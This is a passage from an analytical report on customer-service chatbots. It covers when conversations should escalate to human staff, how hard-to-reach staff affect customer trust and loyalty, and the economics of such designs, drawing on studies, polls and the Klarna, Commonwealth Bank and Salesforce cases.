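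In both versions the bot ended by promising that a representative would get in touch. Participants were therefore rating a bot that had failed to finish the job and was passing them on, much as in a real escalation. In a later experiment with 365 people, all of whom read an angry scenario, Crolic and colleagues varied whether the bot solved the problem. When it did, a name and a face made no difference to how people rated the company. When it left matters unclear, the company scored 4.28 out of seven with the human-like bot and 5.06 with the plain one. (The test of whether solving the problem changed the effect fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.)

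Their explanation is that a human-like bot raises expectations it then fails to meet. In another experiment, people expected more of Jamie than of the plain bot beforehand (5.50 versus 4.94 on a seven-point scale), but rated their performance about equally afterwards. Angry people are quicker to blame someone for the disappointment. When the bot warned people in advance not to expect too much, they no longer expected more of Jamie, and the penalty for being human-like disappeared. Kagan and colleagues similarly found that people were somewhat more willing to use a bot that admitted its limits, at least when little time was at stake.

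A friendly bot is not always a mistake. When Crolic and colleagues ran a version of their study with sad customers instead of angry ones, the sad customers preferred Jamie, the friendly bot. Wharton business school likewise advises firms to use human-like chatbots in some situations and machine-like ones in others.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest as a test of chatbots. Participants chose many of their answers from drop-down menus, and their anger came from a paragraph they had just read. A modern bot that writes fluently may raise expectations even without a portrait, or it may meet them more often. The finding most likely to last is that angry customers didn't mind a human-like bot if it solved their problem.

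### When customers mistake the person for another bot

A failed bot can also affect how customers see the person who replaces it. Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas studied a company that gave its representatives software that suggested replies they could send to customers. The study covered 138 representatives and more than 250,000 conversations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. The software made representatives 22% faster and improved customers' mood overall, but it was much less useful in two situations where the service had already failed.

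The first was repeat complaints. Representatives answered these customers faster too, but the customers' mood barely improved, because the cause was often something like a recurring delivery problem that no reply could fix. The Taobao customer, by contrast, was satisfied after someone found the missing money and refunded it, which took access and authority as well as politeness.

After a bot failed and handed the conversation to a representative, customers who got very quick replies suspected that they were still talking to a machine, and their mood suffered. Slower replies helped rebuild trust.

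The evidence on reply speed is weaker than the evidence on the software as a whole. The company gave representatives access to the software at different times between December 2020 and November 2021, and the *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* report that tenure, workload and earlier speed did not predict who got it first, so the overall comparison is sound. But the company randomised access, not the speed of each reply, and fast replies may have differed in other ways, such as being more generic. Zhang and Narayandas also confirmed their main results with a second statistical method, but they could not use it to check the results on repeat complaints or failed bots because it required averaging each representative's conversations by day.

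It would be perverse for a firm to respond by making frustrated customers wait on purpose. If the problem is that customers can't tell who is answering, a representative can introduce themselves and mention a detail that shows they have read the chat. None of these studies tested that remedy, but it doesn't make the customer wait longer.

### What a warm transfer can and can't do

A representative can refer to what happened earlier only if the firm passes it on. *Operational Strategies for Customer Service*, by Dada, Hathaway and Kagan, fully describes the survey on transfers mentioned earlier. In July 2023, the researchers asked 202 Americans to imagine phoning about their Wi-Fi or phone plan and reaching a representative who couldn't solve the problem. The respondents then chose between a cold transfer to an expert and a warm one, in which the representative stayed on the line to explain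 the problem for them.

About 72% chose the warm transfer. On average, people rated their last warm transfer 3.94 out of five and their last cold transfer 2.54. More respondents had been through a cold transfer (90%) than a warm one (69%).

The survey question that Dada and colleagues reprint only weakly supports the claim that people would wait longer for a warm transfer. It mentions a possible wait for the expert in the same words for both options and gives no times. The survey is good evidence that people dislike repeating themselves, but it doesn't show how much longer they would wait to avoid it.

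The survey also concerned transfers from one person to another. Dada and colleagues assume that chatbots can't make warm transfers, which is out of date for written chats. At Taobao, the customer stayed in the same conversation, and the worker who took over had been supervising it and could look up the history. This is about as warm as a transfer from a bot can be without a formal introduction. Technical escalations went well under this arrangement but emotional ones went badly, so passing on the history doesn't make up for a handoff that comes too late.

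### What should trigger an escalation, and when

Taobao's monitor was supposed to prevent frustration, but it reacted only once customers were already frustrated. A lack of progress would be a better trigger, because it usually comes before anger.

Wang and colleagues had an AI model score the customer's negative feeling in each exchange of the refund chat. The score never rose above two on a five-point scale, so a monitor for anger would have had little to detect. But the failure was plain by the third exchange, because the customer had given two amounts that didn't match and the AI agent had replied that nothing was wrong. Software could check for that kind of contradiction, and for customers who repeat a question in different words, dispute the bot's answer, or ask for a person.

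Some cases should go to a person before the bot tries to help. A firm's records show whether a customer is returning with a problem the firm has failed to solve, and Zhang and Narayandas's results suggest sending that customer to someone who can deal with the cause. An angry first message is another reason to skip the bot, or at least to remove its name and smiling portrait.

For everyone else, the Taobao figures suggest acting after three or four exchanges without progress, well before the seven or so that preceded an emotional escalation. An earlier alarm will also interrupt some chats that the AI agent would have finished alone. When workers stepped in themselves, the chat ran 10% longer than one that a person handled throughout. If an early takeover does the same, the table's figures imply that a correct alarm shortens the chat by 40% of the normal length, because it would otherwise have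 run 50% over. A false alarm lengthens the chat by 58% of the normal length, because the AI agent would have finished in about half the normal time. On time alone, the alarm has to be right about six times in 10 to be worthwhile.

That is a demanding standard, because emotional escalations made up only one in five of the chats that ended either that way or with the AI agent finishing alone. But customer satisfaction matters as well as time. Customers gave low ratings to the chats that the AI agent finished alone, so some of them might have welcomed a false alarm. The calculation also assumes that emotional escalations would have gone as well as workers' own interventions if they had come sooner, which no one has tested.

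Firms also have to decide who responds to the alarm. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers who only supervised AI agents might spot trouble sooner. But they would spend their days with customers already annoyed by a bot, and might lose touch with ordinary service work. Lu told Tuck that such workers would need extra training, incentives and recognition. Taobao's mixed role avoided some of that strain and came with better ratings for the chats that people handled alone, but supervisors who are busy with other customers will miss problems, so they depend more on the alarm. Alibaba could test how early the alarm should go off by randomly assigning chats to different sensitivity settings and counting how many customers in each group come back within the week.

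## What being kept from a person does to trust and loyalty

A customer who gives up on the bank's chatbot without getting the $40 back may just phone next time, decide the bank can't be trusted, or move their money to another bank. The bank loses the customer only in the last case, though pollsters and headline writers often lump all three together. Fairly good evidence shows that bad experiences put people off chatbots, and experiments show that using a bot can make people think less of a firm. It is much harder to show that customers leave because they couldn't reach a person.

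### Giving up on the chatbot

Gartner's survey of businesses and consumers, conducted in February and March 2026, mostly measures distrust of the chatbot. Asked about their latest contact with a company, 49% of respondents were open to using a chatbot, had one been available, but just 7% did so. Only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

Gartner's Eric Keller blames the gap between 49% and 7% on past experience. People like the idea of a chatbot, but when they need help they remember the last one that misunderstood them. He is probably partly right, but the 49% were saying what they would have done if a chatbot had been available, and some were presumably dealing with companies that had none. We also can't tell whether 27% is unusually low without knowing how many people would phone a company again after a bad call.

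Still, the figure fits what Kagan and colleagues found about gatekeeper aversion. Customers who expect the next bot to fail will skip it, so they never find out whether it was better.

Gartner (2026) reported in August that half of the customers in the same survey said contact was easier when companies used generative AI, while 87% said the option of reaching a person was essential. Someone can like a quick bot and still want to be able to reach a person. When Gartner asked customers who were unwilling to use AI what might change their minds, the most common answer was the ability to switch to a person. The 87% figure is therefore best read as the share of customers who want that option as a condition for using the bot. It doesn't show how many would leave a company that didn't offer it, because people can call something essential in a survey without acting on it.

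Qualtrics, which sells customer feedback software, surveyed more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries in the third quarter of 2025. Nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, almost four times the rate for AI in general, according to Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025). Some of these customers may have seen no benefit because the AI solved their problem no faster than a person would have, so "fails" in the title is a strong word. Half of consumers worried that companies' use of AI would stop them from reaching a human being.

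But in the same survey, the share of customers who said they were likely to trust a company rose by about three percentage points in a year, to 76%, according to CX Dive, a trade news site. People can evidently be disappointed by AI support while trusting companies more overall. These averages cover all kinds of dealings with companies, though, so trust in the firms with the worst bots could still have fallen.

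### Why the firm gets the blame

Experiments by Castelo and colleagues provide the best evidence that a bot can harm a firm's reputation even when it works well. In one, at a coffee shop in the Netherlands, a humanoid robot took some customers' orders and a person took the others. Customers who ordered from the robot gave 8.8% lower ratings for satisfaction and willingness to recommend the shop, according to Science Says' *How to get people to like your chatbot*, a summary for marketers. In an online experiment, telling people that a bot had served them lowered their ratings by about 8.5%.

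Castelo and colleagues attribute this to customers' belief that firms use bots to cut costs. Customers assume that a company has to choose between saving money and giving good service. They have no complaint about what the bot did, so they direct their distrust at the firm.

Two changes to the service support this explanation. When customers got a 20% discount for using the bot, the gap in scores shrank to 0.39%, presumably because they now shared in the savings. When the bot was clearly better than a person, answering just as accurately but much faster, customers preferred it. Science Says reports that they were 75% more likely to stay with the brand, but it gives no starting rate for this relative increase, and the experiments measured only immediate reactions.

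*Creating Customer Service Bots That People Don't Hate* (Boegershausen, Castelo and colleagues, 2023) turns the findings into advice for managers. In comments to the University of Alberta, Castelo advised firms to buy the best bot available or offer a discount, and perhaps to wait until better technology is affordable. A discount makes more sense when a customer is buying a coffee than when their bank owes them $40. According to Science Says, almost all American phone companies instead charge a fee to speak to a representative about tasks that their automated lines can handle. The fee and the discount create the same price difference, but a fee seems more likely to confirm the customer's suspicions.

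These experiments didn't test what happens when customers have to search for a way to reach a person. If the explanation is right, hiding that option should make things worse, since it is hard to see how hiding a phone number benefits the customer.

Later research supports parts of the explanation. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled 146 studies in which a machine and a person performed equally well. Participants trusted the two about equally and were about equally satisfied. But in service encounters they rated the machine 0.59 standard deviations less likeable and 0.87 standard deviations less committed to meeting customers' needs. The second gap is large and roughly what Castelo and colleagues would predict, though only three studies measured it.

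Zhou and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with studies of imagined encounters. They grouped commitment to the customer with qualities such as rapport and empathy, and machines scored worse on this group in the imagined encounters but not in the real ones. Castelo and colleagues used real interactions, which makes their result more convincing.

*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) finds that, in jobs that involve upholding moral rules, consumers suspect AI systems of fewer ulterior motives than they do people. This is understandable, since software doesn't want money or status. But a customer can believe that a chatbot has no selfish motives and still be suspicious of the bank that installed it. Zhou and colleagues' finding on trust has the same limitation, because it concerns trust in the machine or person that participants dealt with. A firm that hides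 its staff behind a trusted machine could still lose customers' trust.

### When the answer is no

Some customers get the right answer but don't like it. Bain's *When Bots Say No, Customers Don’t Let Go* (2025) describes a bank customer who disputes a fee. If a representative and then a supervisor refuse to reverse it, the customer may shout a bit but eventually moves on. If a bot refuses, Bain argues, most people will insist on a person, "if only to have someone to argue with", because a refusal from a machine feels less legitimate.

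If this is right, a bank can't get rid of escalations just by giving its bot more authority. If the bot correctly turned down their $40 claims, many customers would still go to a representative, who would have to turn them down again.

Bain's figures don't test the claim, however, because they compare simple tasks with complex ones rather than bots with people. American customers of banks and telecoms companies give net promoter scores of 40 to 50 for simple digital tasks and sometimes below zero for complex ones. (A net promoter score is the share of customers who would recommend a company minus the share who are critical of it.) Customers dealing with a fraudulent charge are likely to be unhappier than customers ordering cheques, whether a bot or a person helps them.

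Experiments suggest that people may take bad news better from a machine than from a person. In six of the studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled, the two sides had opposing aims, and participants were about half a standard deviation more satisfied with a machine opponent than with a human one. NYSSCPA, an accountants' society in New York, describes an experiment in which everyone chatted with a bot but only half the participants knew it. Those who knew reacted better when the bot couldn't solve the problem, but when the issue was critical, learning that it was a bot weakened people's trust.

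Both sides could be right, because a customer who is less upset by a bot's refusal may still ask for a person, who might say yes. This is sensible if the bank's representatives often overrule the bot's refusals, which the bank could check. Bain itself expects customers to become more willing to accept a bot's decision once they learn that people don't give better ones, though it thinks this could take many years.

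### Two polls and two products

Much of what the press reports about customers' feelings comes from companies with something to sell. Parloa, which sells AI agents, paid for the online poll mentioned earlier, which ran in spring 2026 and was published as *Consumer Patience Index 2026* (2026). AnswerConnect, which sells human receptionist services, paid for a poll of 6,000 adults in the United States, Britain and Canada at about the same time, published as *AI is transforming the customer experience, but what do real customers think* (2026).

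Each company's poll favored its own product. In Parloa's poll, 85% said they would be likely to embrace an automated system that resolved their issue nine times out of 10. In AnswerConnect's, 85% said they would rather speak to a real person than to AI when contacting a business.

The same people could easily give both answers. Parloa asked about a bot that nearly always works, and it is hard to see why many people would turn that down. AnswerConnect didn't specify how good the AI was, so people probably pictured the bots they had already used. Each company drew the conclusion that suited it. Parloa (2026) called resistance to automation "fundamentally a performance problem" that a better AI agent would solve. AnswerConnect's chief executive, Natalie Ruiz, said that AI "isn’t failing because of the technology" but because it takes away the feeling of being understood (AnswerConnect, 2026).

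The Metrigy poll mentioned earlier is a fairer test of these two views. People preferred a person almost as strongly when assured that either a person or a chatbot would resolve the issue. This favours AnswerConnect's view, at least for stated preferences.

Both polls also contain results that don't suit their sponsors. Two thirds of Parloa's respondents would rather wait longer for a person who can fully resolve their issue than get faster automated help that is slightly less accurate. In AnswerConnect's poll, 71% said resolving the reason for their call mattered most, while 43% said the same of friendliness. Slightly more of AnswerConnect's respondents named waiting on hold as their greatest frustration (31%) than named talking to a bot (30%), whereas Parloa's put the bot first. So the bias comes from the choice of questions and headlines, and there is no sign that either company invented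 its numbers.

AnswerConnect polled people directly about trust, and 57% said they would trust a business less if it mainly used AI for customer service, up from 53% about six months earlier. That four-point rise between two polls is modest, though AnswerConnect describes such changes as a growing backlash. Respondents were also predicting their reaction to an imagined business.

Parloa's poll results became more dramatic as they spread. Parloa announced in a press release that one in three Americans would rather switch brands than wait on hold. The exact figure was 29.9%, from a light-hearted question in which 12% said they would rather text an ex. Tangermann then covered the poll under a headline about customers ditching companies that force them to talk to AI. But the question was about waiting on hold, and people on hold are usually waiting for a person. A bot that answered at once would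 spare them the wait.

The poll also found that 34.9% had switched brands after a bad customer service experience, whether or not a bot was involved. By August, a sponsored article by Parloa, carried by Reuters (2026), had restated this as nearly 35% switching after "just one bad support interaction". Parloa's index reports that 44.1% cancelled a subscription on the spot, while its press release lists "rage-quitting a service subscription" at 32%. These figures may come from different questions, but neither document explains the difference.

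### Threatening to leave

Surveys of this kind probably overstate how many customers leave. Ticking a box takes a second, while changing banks means moving a salary and every regular payment, possibly to a bank with an equally bad chatbot. Many people who are angry enough to leave on the day of the argument also no longer are a month later.

In *Contrasting the drivers of switching intent and switching behavior in contractual service*, Wirtz, Xiao and colleagues (2014) followed a panel that included subscribers to every mobile phone company in one market. They asked people every four months whether they planned to switch, then recorded who did. Plans to switch depended on a few factors, all to do with how attractive the result would be, while actual switching had different drivers. Wirtz and colleagues relate this to construal level theory, which holds that people judge a distant choice by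 how desirable it is and an immediate one more by how practical it is. On that account, a poll taken straight after a bad chat mainly measures how attractive leaving seems. The study predates modern chatbots, but changing phone companies still takes effort.

There is little evidence on whether bots themselves drive customers away. *Artificial intelligence chatbots versus human agents in customer satisfaction* (Baghirov, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 887 chats at an investment firm for private customers, a behavioural measure of retention, and an experiment on 989 people. Chatbots did better with routine transactions, while human representatives did better when the relationship mattered, because their warmth built trust, which raised both satisfaction and retention.

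This suggests that a firm risks little loyalty by automating balance enquiries and more by automating conversations with worried investors. But Baghirov and colleagues compared customers who chatted with a bot with customers who chatted with a person, and the two groups may have differed from the start. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of wanting a person and being unable to reach one. A better study would vary how easy it is to find the option to reach a person, then record which customers were still with the firm a year later. The ratings that Wang and colleagues collected at Taobao can't show this effect on loyalty either, because customers were rating a single chat.

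Firms can also underestimate the damage. Only 29% of customers in Qualtrics' survey told the company after a bad experience, down 7.5 points since 2021, and 30% told nobody, up nine points. Bad experiences led customers to spend less 47% of the time. These figures are self-reported and cover bad experiences of every kind. A firm that tracks only complaints and closed accounts will miss a customer who quietly moves half their shopping elsewhere, because that customer still counts as retained.

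### When people prefer the bot

A minority of customers prefer AI, and polls differ on whether that share is growing. Metrigy put it at 13%, up from 11.6% in 2024, according to Smart Customer Service. AnswerConnect found a drop from 7% to 5%. In a SurveyMonkey poll, 8% preferred AI, and their most common reasons were availability (41%), speed (37%) and more accurate information (30%).

Many more people will use a bot for small tasks, even though they don't prefer it in general. Answering Service Care's *Should This Call Be AI or Human?*, a poll of 2,003 American consumers, found that 36% were comfortable letting AI handle tasks like checking a balance or tracking a delivery, while 67% wanted a person when something important was at stake. Answering Service Care sells answering services, but its result fits the pattern Baghirov and colleagues found.

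Speed matters less to customers than firms might hope. In Twilio's *Inside the Conversational AI Revolution*, 92% of consumers said AI typically replies within 30 seconds, but they were willing to wait up to 8.5 minutes for a person and only 4.3 minutes for AI. Castelo and colleagues found that a much faster bot could beat a person, but their bot also answered all the customers' questions, whereas a customer who gets a quick but unhelpful reply still has to join another queue.

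Some people prefer a machine because it isn't a person. Holthöwer (2026), in *When robots feel less judging than humans*, argues that this can give service robots an advantage when customers fear being judged. A customer who has overdrawn their account for the third time this year might rather explain it to a chatbot. But this advantage is unlikely to help the bank when a cash machine has paid out too little, because the customer has nothing to be embarrassed about.

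Keeping a matter private from staff is also different from keeping personal data private. In Qualtrics' survey, 53% of consumers worried that companies using AI to automate their dealings with customers would misuse personal data. This was the most common worry, up eight points in a year. Customers' preferences also seem to depend on the type of service, according to an account in Stuff (2025) of research on more than half a million service interactions at a large North American retailer. Customers there often used chat for questions about orders and coupons, but tended to want a transfer to a person for questions about shipping or payment.

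### Getting round the bot, or sending another

Customers stuck with a bot usually start by asking for a person. In AnswerConnect's poll, 82% had done so at some point. Parloa found that people most often tried to get past an automated system by asking politely, but 34.8% of those who tried had repeatedly pressed zero or random digits, and 17% had sworn at it. Some phone systems respond to these tricks, so customers have a reason to keep trying them.

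Others avoid the bot by choosing a different channel from the start. When Parloa asked people what they do first when they have a problem, 38.9% said they would call, 18% would use a chat or AI assistant, and 9.5% would go to social media. After a bad experience, 27% had complained on social media or in reviews, and 48.9% had told friends and family. Complaining publicly can be a rational way to get help if the firm's social media staff have more authority than its chatbot, but it also tells other customers about the problem.

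More customers are turning to AI tools that the firm doesn't control. In their latest service interaction, customers were about three times as likely to use an outside tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini as a company's own chatbot, according to Gartner (2026). Since 7% used a company chatbot, this suggests roughly a fifth used an outside tool. Gartner says such use nearly doubled in a year. Parloa's figure of 9.6% is lower, but it counts only people who ask ChatGPT, Claude or a similar tool first.

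An outside tool can explain how card disputes work and draft a firm letter to the bank, but it can't normally see the bank's records or refund the $40. Keller notes that customers still come to the company for transactions, account details and complex problems. If outside tools answer more of the easy questions, company chatbots will get a harder mix of cases and may fail more often, even if the software is improving.

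The next step is for customers to send an AI agent to deal with the firm for them. The closest evidence is Gartner's finding that most customers who use generative AI, and 74% of those who are business customers, have had it complete a task for them. But those tasks could be as simple as booking an appointment, and the figures don't show how many people have used an AI agent to argue with a company's chatbot.

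Such agents could keep trying to reach a firm's staff long after a person would give up. In Parloa's poll, 55.5% said they would give an automated system less than three minutes, but an AI agent could wait on hold all afternoon and ask for a representative 50 times. The queue for staff might then fill up with customers who would once have given up, including some with weak claims. If so, the bank would have to hire more people, let its bot settle more disputes, or find a way to block the agents.

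## What a firm gains and loses by making people hard to reach

A bank that owes a customer $40 may lose that customer if nobody at the bank will talk to them. But the bank also saves money, because it doesn't pay a representative to take the call and may never have to pay the refund. Researchers have modelled this trade-off in some detail, but there is less evidence from real firms, and most of it comes from the firms themselves.

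### Making a complaint cost more than it is worth

In *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, Dukes and Zhu (2019) built a mathematical model of a firm with two levels of customer service. First-line representatives can pay only limited compensation. A customer who wants more has to escalate to a manager, which carries a "hassle cost" of time, effort and annoyance. Customers escalate only if the extra money they expect is worth more to them than the hassle.

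Suppose a bank owes 100 customers $40 each. First-line staff can credit $10, but only a manager can pay the other $30. Reaching the manager is a hassle, and the minimum payment that would make it worthwhile varies evenly across customers from $0 to $60. For half of them, $30 is enough. The bank pays $10 to all 100 customers and another $30 to 50 of them, for a total of $2,500 instead of the $4,000 it owes.

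The $1,500 the bank saves is owed to 50 people with valid claims. The other 50 get their money, but only after hassle that costs them $15 each on average, or $750 in all. Customers therefore lose $2,250 in total, while the bank gains $1,500.

Dukes and Zhu argue that the two levels screen out illegitimate claims as well as minor ones. In the example, someone with a made-up complaint might expect the manager to believe them one time in three. The extra $30 is then worth $10 to them on average, and one in six would escalate. The bank can truthfully say that its procedure discourages fraud, but it also costs half of its honest customers $30 each.

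The model's main result is that a firm can be more profitable with tiered service than without it. Avoiding the cost of staff who could solve the problem is a "collateral benefit", according to the Star Tribune's *Your call is important to us*. Zhu told the newspaper that the researchers had relied on anecdotes and published reports rather than measuring customer service at real firms. The model therefore explains why hassle can be profitable, but not how many firms create it for that reason. In a summary of the research, *Why Is Customer Service So Bad?*, Dukes and Zhu write that some companies deliberately make callers go through extra steps in the hope that they will give up. That is plausible, but the model covers profits and isn't evidence of what managers intend.

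Competition weakens a firm's incentive to make people hard to reach, because customers who leave take their future business with them. According to RetailWire, Zhu thinks firms fighting for market share tend to value customer service, and suspects that even Amazon would let its service decline once it dominated its market. Doctorow (2026) similarly argues in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots* that bad service saves money only for companies that have "hostages, not customers". He also believes that most large firms use customer service to wear people down, but offers little evidence beyond experiences that most readers will recognise.

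Competition may not be enough to stop firms from making their staff hard to reach. Few people know how a bank handles disputed charges until they dispute one, so a bank gains few new customers by handling them well.

A chatbot with no authority to pay refunds fits into this model as the first level of service. Whether it adds to the hassle depends on how the firm sets it up. A bot that immediately tells customers it can't help and passes them on may be less trouble than 20 minutes on hold, in which case more people will claim what the bank owes them. Fewer will if the bot keeps returning them to the same menu. If customers could send their own AI agents to wait in the queue, the hassle would fall to almost nothing and the bank in the example would have to pay nearly the full $4,000.

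### Sludge by design and by accident

Sludge is effort or delay in a process that discourages people from getting what they are entitled to. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the word. Some effort is legitimate. A bank has to check who is calling and what the cash machine recorded, because both checks help it reach the right decision. Putting the link to a representative three screens deep adds effort without helping the bank decide whether the customer should get $40.

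A manager may hide the link to staff on purpose, having noticed that the bank pays fewer refunds when people can't reach anyone. The link can also end up hidden without anyone wanting to withhold refunds. A team that earns a bonus for raising the containment rate, the share of chats that never reach staff, will keep whichever layout raises it, and may not know that some customers gave up.

Customers can't tell whether the barrier is accidental or deliberate, but the remedies differ. If it is accidental, the bank can remove the reason for it by paying the bonus for problems solved. If it is deliberate, managers already know what a better measure would show, and they will need another reason to change, such as losing customers or paying fines. An accidental barrier becomes deliberate once managers have seen how many valid claims disappear under the new layout and have decided to keep it.

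### How a chatbot can give staff more time

Dada and colleagues offer a more hopeful model, in which adding a chatbot can improve the service that people provide. The firm decides how many first-line representatives to employ, how well to train its bot, and whether representatives who fail to solve a problem on the first attempt should try again or make a warm or cold transfer to an expert. Customers compare the channels and pick one, or take their business elsewhere.

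In the worked example, a representative's first attempt takes six units of time and succeeds 70% of the time. A second attempt takes 15 units and always succeeds. New customers can't get through while the representative is busy, so a long second attempt means turning some of them away. Without a bot, the firm earns most by giving every difficult case to an expert by cold transfer. With a bot serving some customers, the firm can let representatives make the second attempt themselves.

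| Design | First-line staff | When the first attempt fails | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best design without a bot | 3 | Cold transfer | 1.70 |
| Add a bot and change nothing else | 3 | Cold transfer | 2.40 |
| Add a bot and let staff finish cases | 3 | Try again | 2.70 |
| Add a bot and cut staff | 1 | Cold transfer | 2.76 |
| Best design overall | 2 | Try again | 2.82 |

In the best design, the firm employs one fewer person than before, but customers who reach a representative are no longer transferred. The bot solves only 29% of the cases it gets.

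But the margin is small. A firm that keeps a single representative and transfers every difficult case earns only about 2% less than one with the best design, and if wages are higher, the single representative is more profitable. Dada and colleagues examined 12 combinations of wages and bot costs. In six, the firm did best with a bot alongside representatives who never transfer customers; in three, with no first-line staff; in two, with one representative who always made cold transfers; and in one, with no bot. A chatbot can therefore pay for better service, but a firm that cares only about profit will not always spend the money that way.

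The model also depends on customers being able to choose. Dada and colleagues assume that the firm tells people how well each channel performs, that it keeps its word, and that every customer it lets in eventually gets a solution, from an expert if the bot fails. None of these assumptions holds if the firm hides the way to reach a person. Some customers then use the bot because they can't find anything else, and some never reach an expert, so the time the bot frees up for experts doesn't help them.

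The two models also differ in what a solved problem is worth to the firm. In Dada and colleagues' model, the firm earns money whenever it resolves a request, so it gains nothing when a customer gives up. The firm in Dukes and Zhu's model does gain, because it avoids paying compensation. The same bank may have a financial reason to connect someone who wants to open an account and to delay someone who wants $40 back.

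Dada and colleagues' figures for the bot are now dated. They thought good bots were expensive for most firms, and in those scenarios the best design had a bot that solved at most 59% of cases. In their cheapest scenario, it was worth training the bot to solve 83% to 90%, and the firm kept first-line representatives only if wages were low. Better and cheaper AI has moved many firms towards that scenario, where customers would depend on being able to reach the experts behind the bot.

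### How many customers a firm can afford to lose

Hiding the option to reach a person benefits a firm financially only if few enough customers leave because of it. In another invented example, a bank saves $6 each time its chatbot keeps a customer from reaching staff, and it earns $120 a year from each customer. Keeping 100 customers from reaching staff once each saves $600, as much as the bank earns from five customers in a year. Hiding the option therefore loses money over a year if more than 5% of those customers leave because of it.

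That calculation assumes that nobody comes back. If 40% of these customers contact the bank again and reach staff, the bank has only postponed those conversations. It saves $360 instead of $600, and the break-even point falls to 3%. In general,

break-even share = (saving per contact × share who don't come back) ÷ yearly value of a customer.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

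| What happens to the people kept inside | Saving per contact | Break-even loss of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes back | $6.00 | 5% |
| 40% come back and reach staff | $3.60 | 3% |
| 40% come back, and each of those conversations costs $9 | $2.40 | 2% |
| 40% come back at the usual cost, and the rest each give up a $40 refund | $27.60 | 23% |

A repeat conversation could easily cost more than the original would have. The $9 figure is based on the assumption that it runs 50% longer, as emotional escalations did at Taobao.

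The last row shows that the incentive is much stronger when refunds are at stake. If the bank saves only on staff time, losing a few customers cancels the gain, but if it also keeps $40 from everyone who gives up, it can lose more than a fifth of them and still profit, before any fines. A firm that wants to know whether its chatbot is creating sludge should therefore look first at complaints where it owes the customer money.

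Counting only one year of earnings makes hiding the option to reach a person look better for the bank than it is. If a typical customer would have stayed for three years, the bank loses $360 when one leaves, and the 3% threshold falls to 1%. The threshold falls further if other customers stay but move some of their business elsewhere.

A firm should count as losses only the customers who leave because the option to reach a person is hidden. Polls probably overstate this number, but a firm could measure it by immediately connecting a random half of the customers who ask for a person, then comparing how many in each half leave. If 10% of its customers normally leave each year, it would need about 1,800 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point difference. A large bank could probably enroll that many in a few days, but the result would take a year.

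### Klarna's savings and its return to hiring

In February 2024, Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in a month, two thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. According to the announcement, carried by FF News as *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, customers were as satisfied as they were with human representatives, finished in under two minutes instead of 11, and came back with the same problem 25% less often.

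When Klarna filed to go public, it estimated that the assistant had saved $39 million in 2024, The Information reported. If the assistant kept up its first month's pace all year, that is about $1.40 per conversation. If the bank in the invented example saved that little, it would break even if it lost just over 1% of customers. Many of Klarna's conversations were probably quick questions that would have cost little to answer without the assistant.

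In May 2025 Klarna began recruiting people again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that "cost unfortunately seems to have been a too predominant evaluation factor", and that the result was lower quality. He also said that customers should always be able to reach a person. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, presents this as a reversal. Klarna's principles had reversed, but the hiring began with only two freelance representatives in a pilot, and a spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "very much still AI-first".

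Klarna had never got rid of human agents altogether. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped the new remote workers would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" Klarna was using through outside contractors. The technology writer Gergely Orosz, who tested the bot in 2024, found that it mostly repeated the help pages and then quickly passed him to staff. Klarna is therefore a poor example of a firm that made its staff hard to reach. By Siemiatkowski's account, its mistake was giving too much weight to cost when judging the service as a whole.

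The chatbot kept growing, and by November 2025 it was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million, Siemiatkowski said on an earnings call. Yet Klarna's spending on customer service and operations rose from $42 million to $50 million in a year, Customer Experience Dive (2025) reported. The savings could still be real, because Klarna had 32% more active users than a year earlier. Spending per user therefore fell by about 10%, though this category includes more than customer support.

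The claims about quality are harder to check. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna had lost experienced staff. Klarna said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with people. But the assistant got the simple questions and staff got the rest, so similar scores may not mean similar quality. In May 2025 a spokesperson was still citing a 25% fall in repeat issues and an 82% improvement in response times. These match the figures from the first month, so they are little help in judging how the service had changed since.

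In February 2026 Klarna (2026) reported that its revenue had grown by 104% since 2022 while its headcount had fallen by 49%. According to its results, more than 120 million consumers used its services in the second quarter of 2026. This growth makes it unlikely that customers left in large numbers over the chatbot. But a smaller loss could easily go unnoticed, and Klarna's figures don't show how many more customers it might have kept with better service.

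### Two firms that cut support staff

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot that had, by its account, reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted it had wrongly judged the jobs to be unnecessary, and let the affected staff keep them.

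The bank misjudged its workload. A bot can answer thousands of calls a week without reducing the number that reach staff, if customers are calling more often or have to call again. The bank never reported that customers had left because of the bot, and 45 jobs are very few for a bank of its size. The case is a good reason to see how many calls remain before cutting staff, but it is weak evidence of how well the bot worked.

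Salesforce, which sells business software, made much larger cuts and didn't reverse them in the same way. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in a 2025 podcast that he had reduced the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were handling around half of customer conversations. The company said it had stopped replacing support engineers who left and had moved hundreds of employees to other jobs, so it dismissed fewer people than the drop of about 4,000 suggests.

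If Benioff's figures are right, AI can take over a large share of support without causing the service to fail. But Salesforce sells these AI agents, so it has a strong interest in presenting them as a success. Its customers are also businesses, and many have a contact on its sales team they can call when the chatbot fails, which someone with a $40 dispute at a bank does not have.

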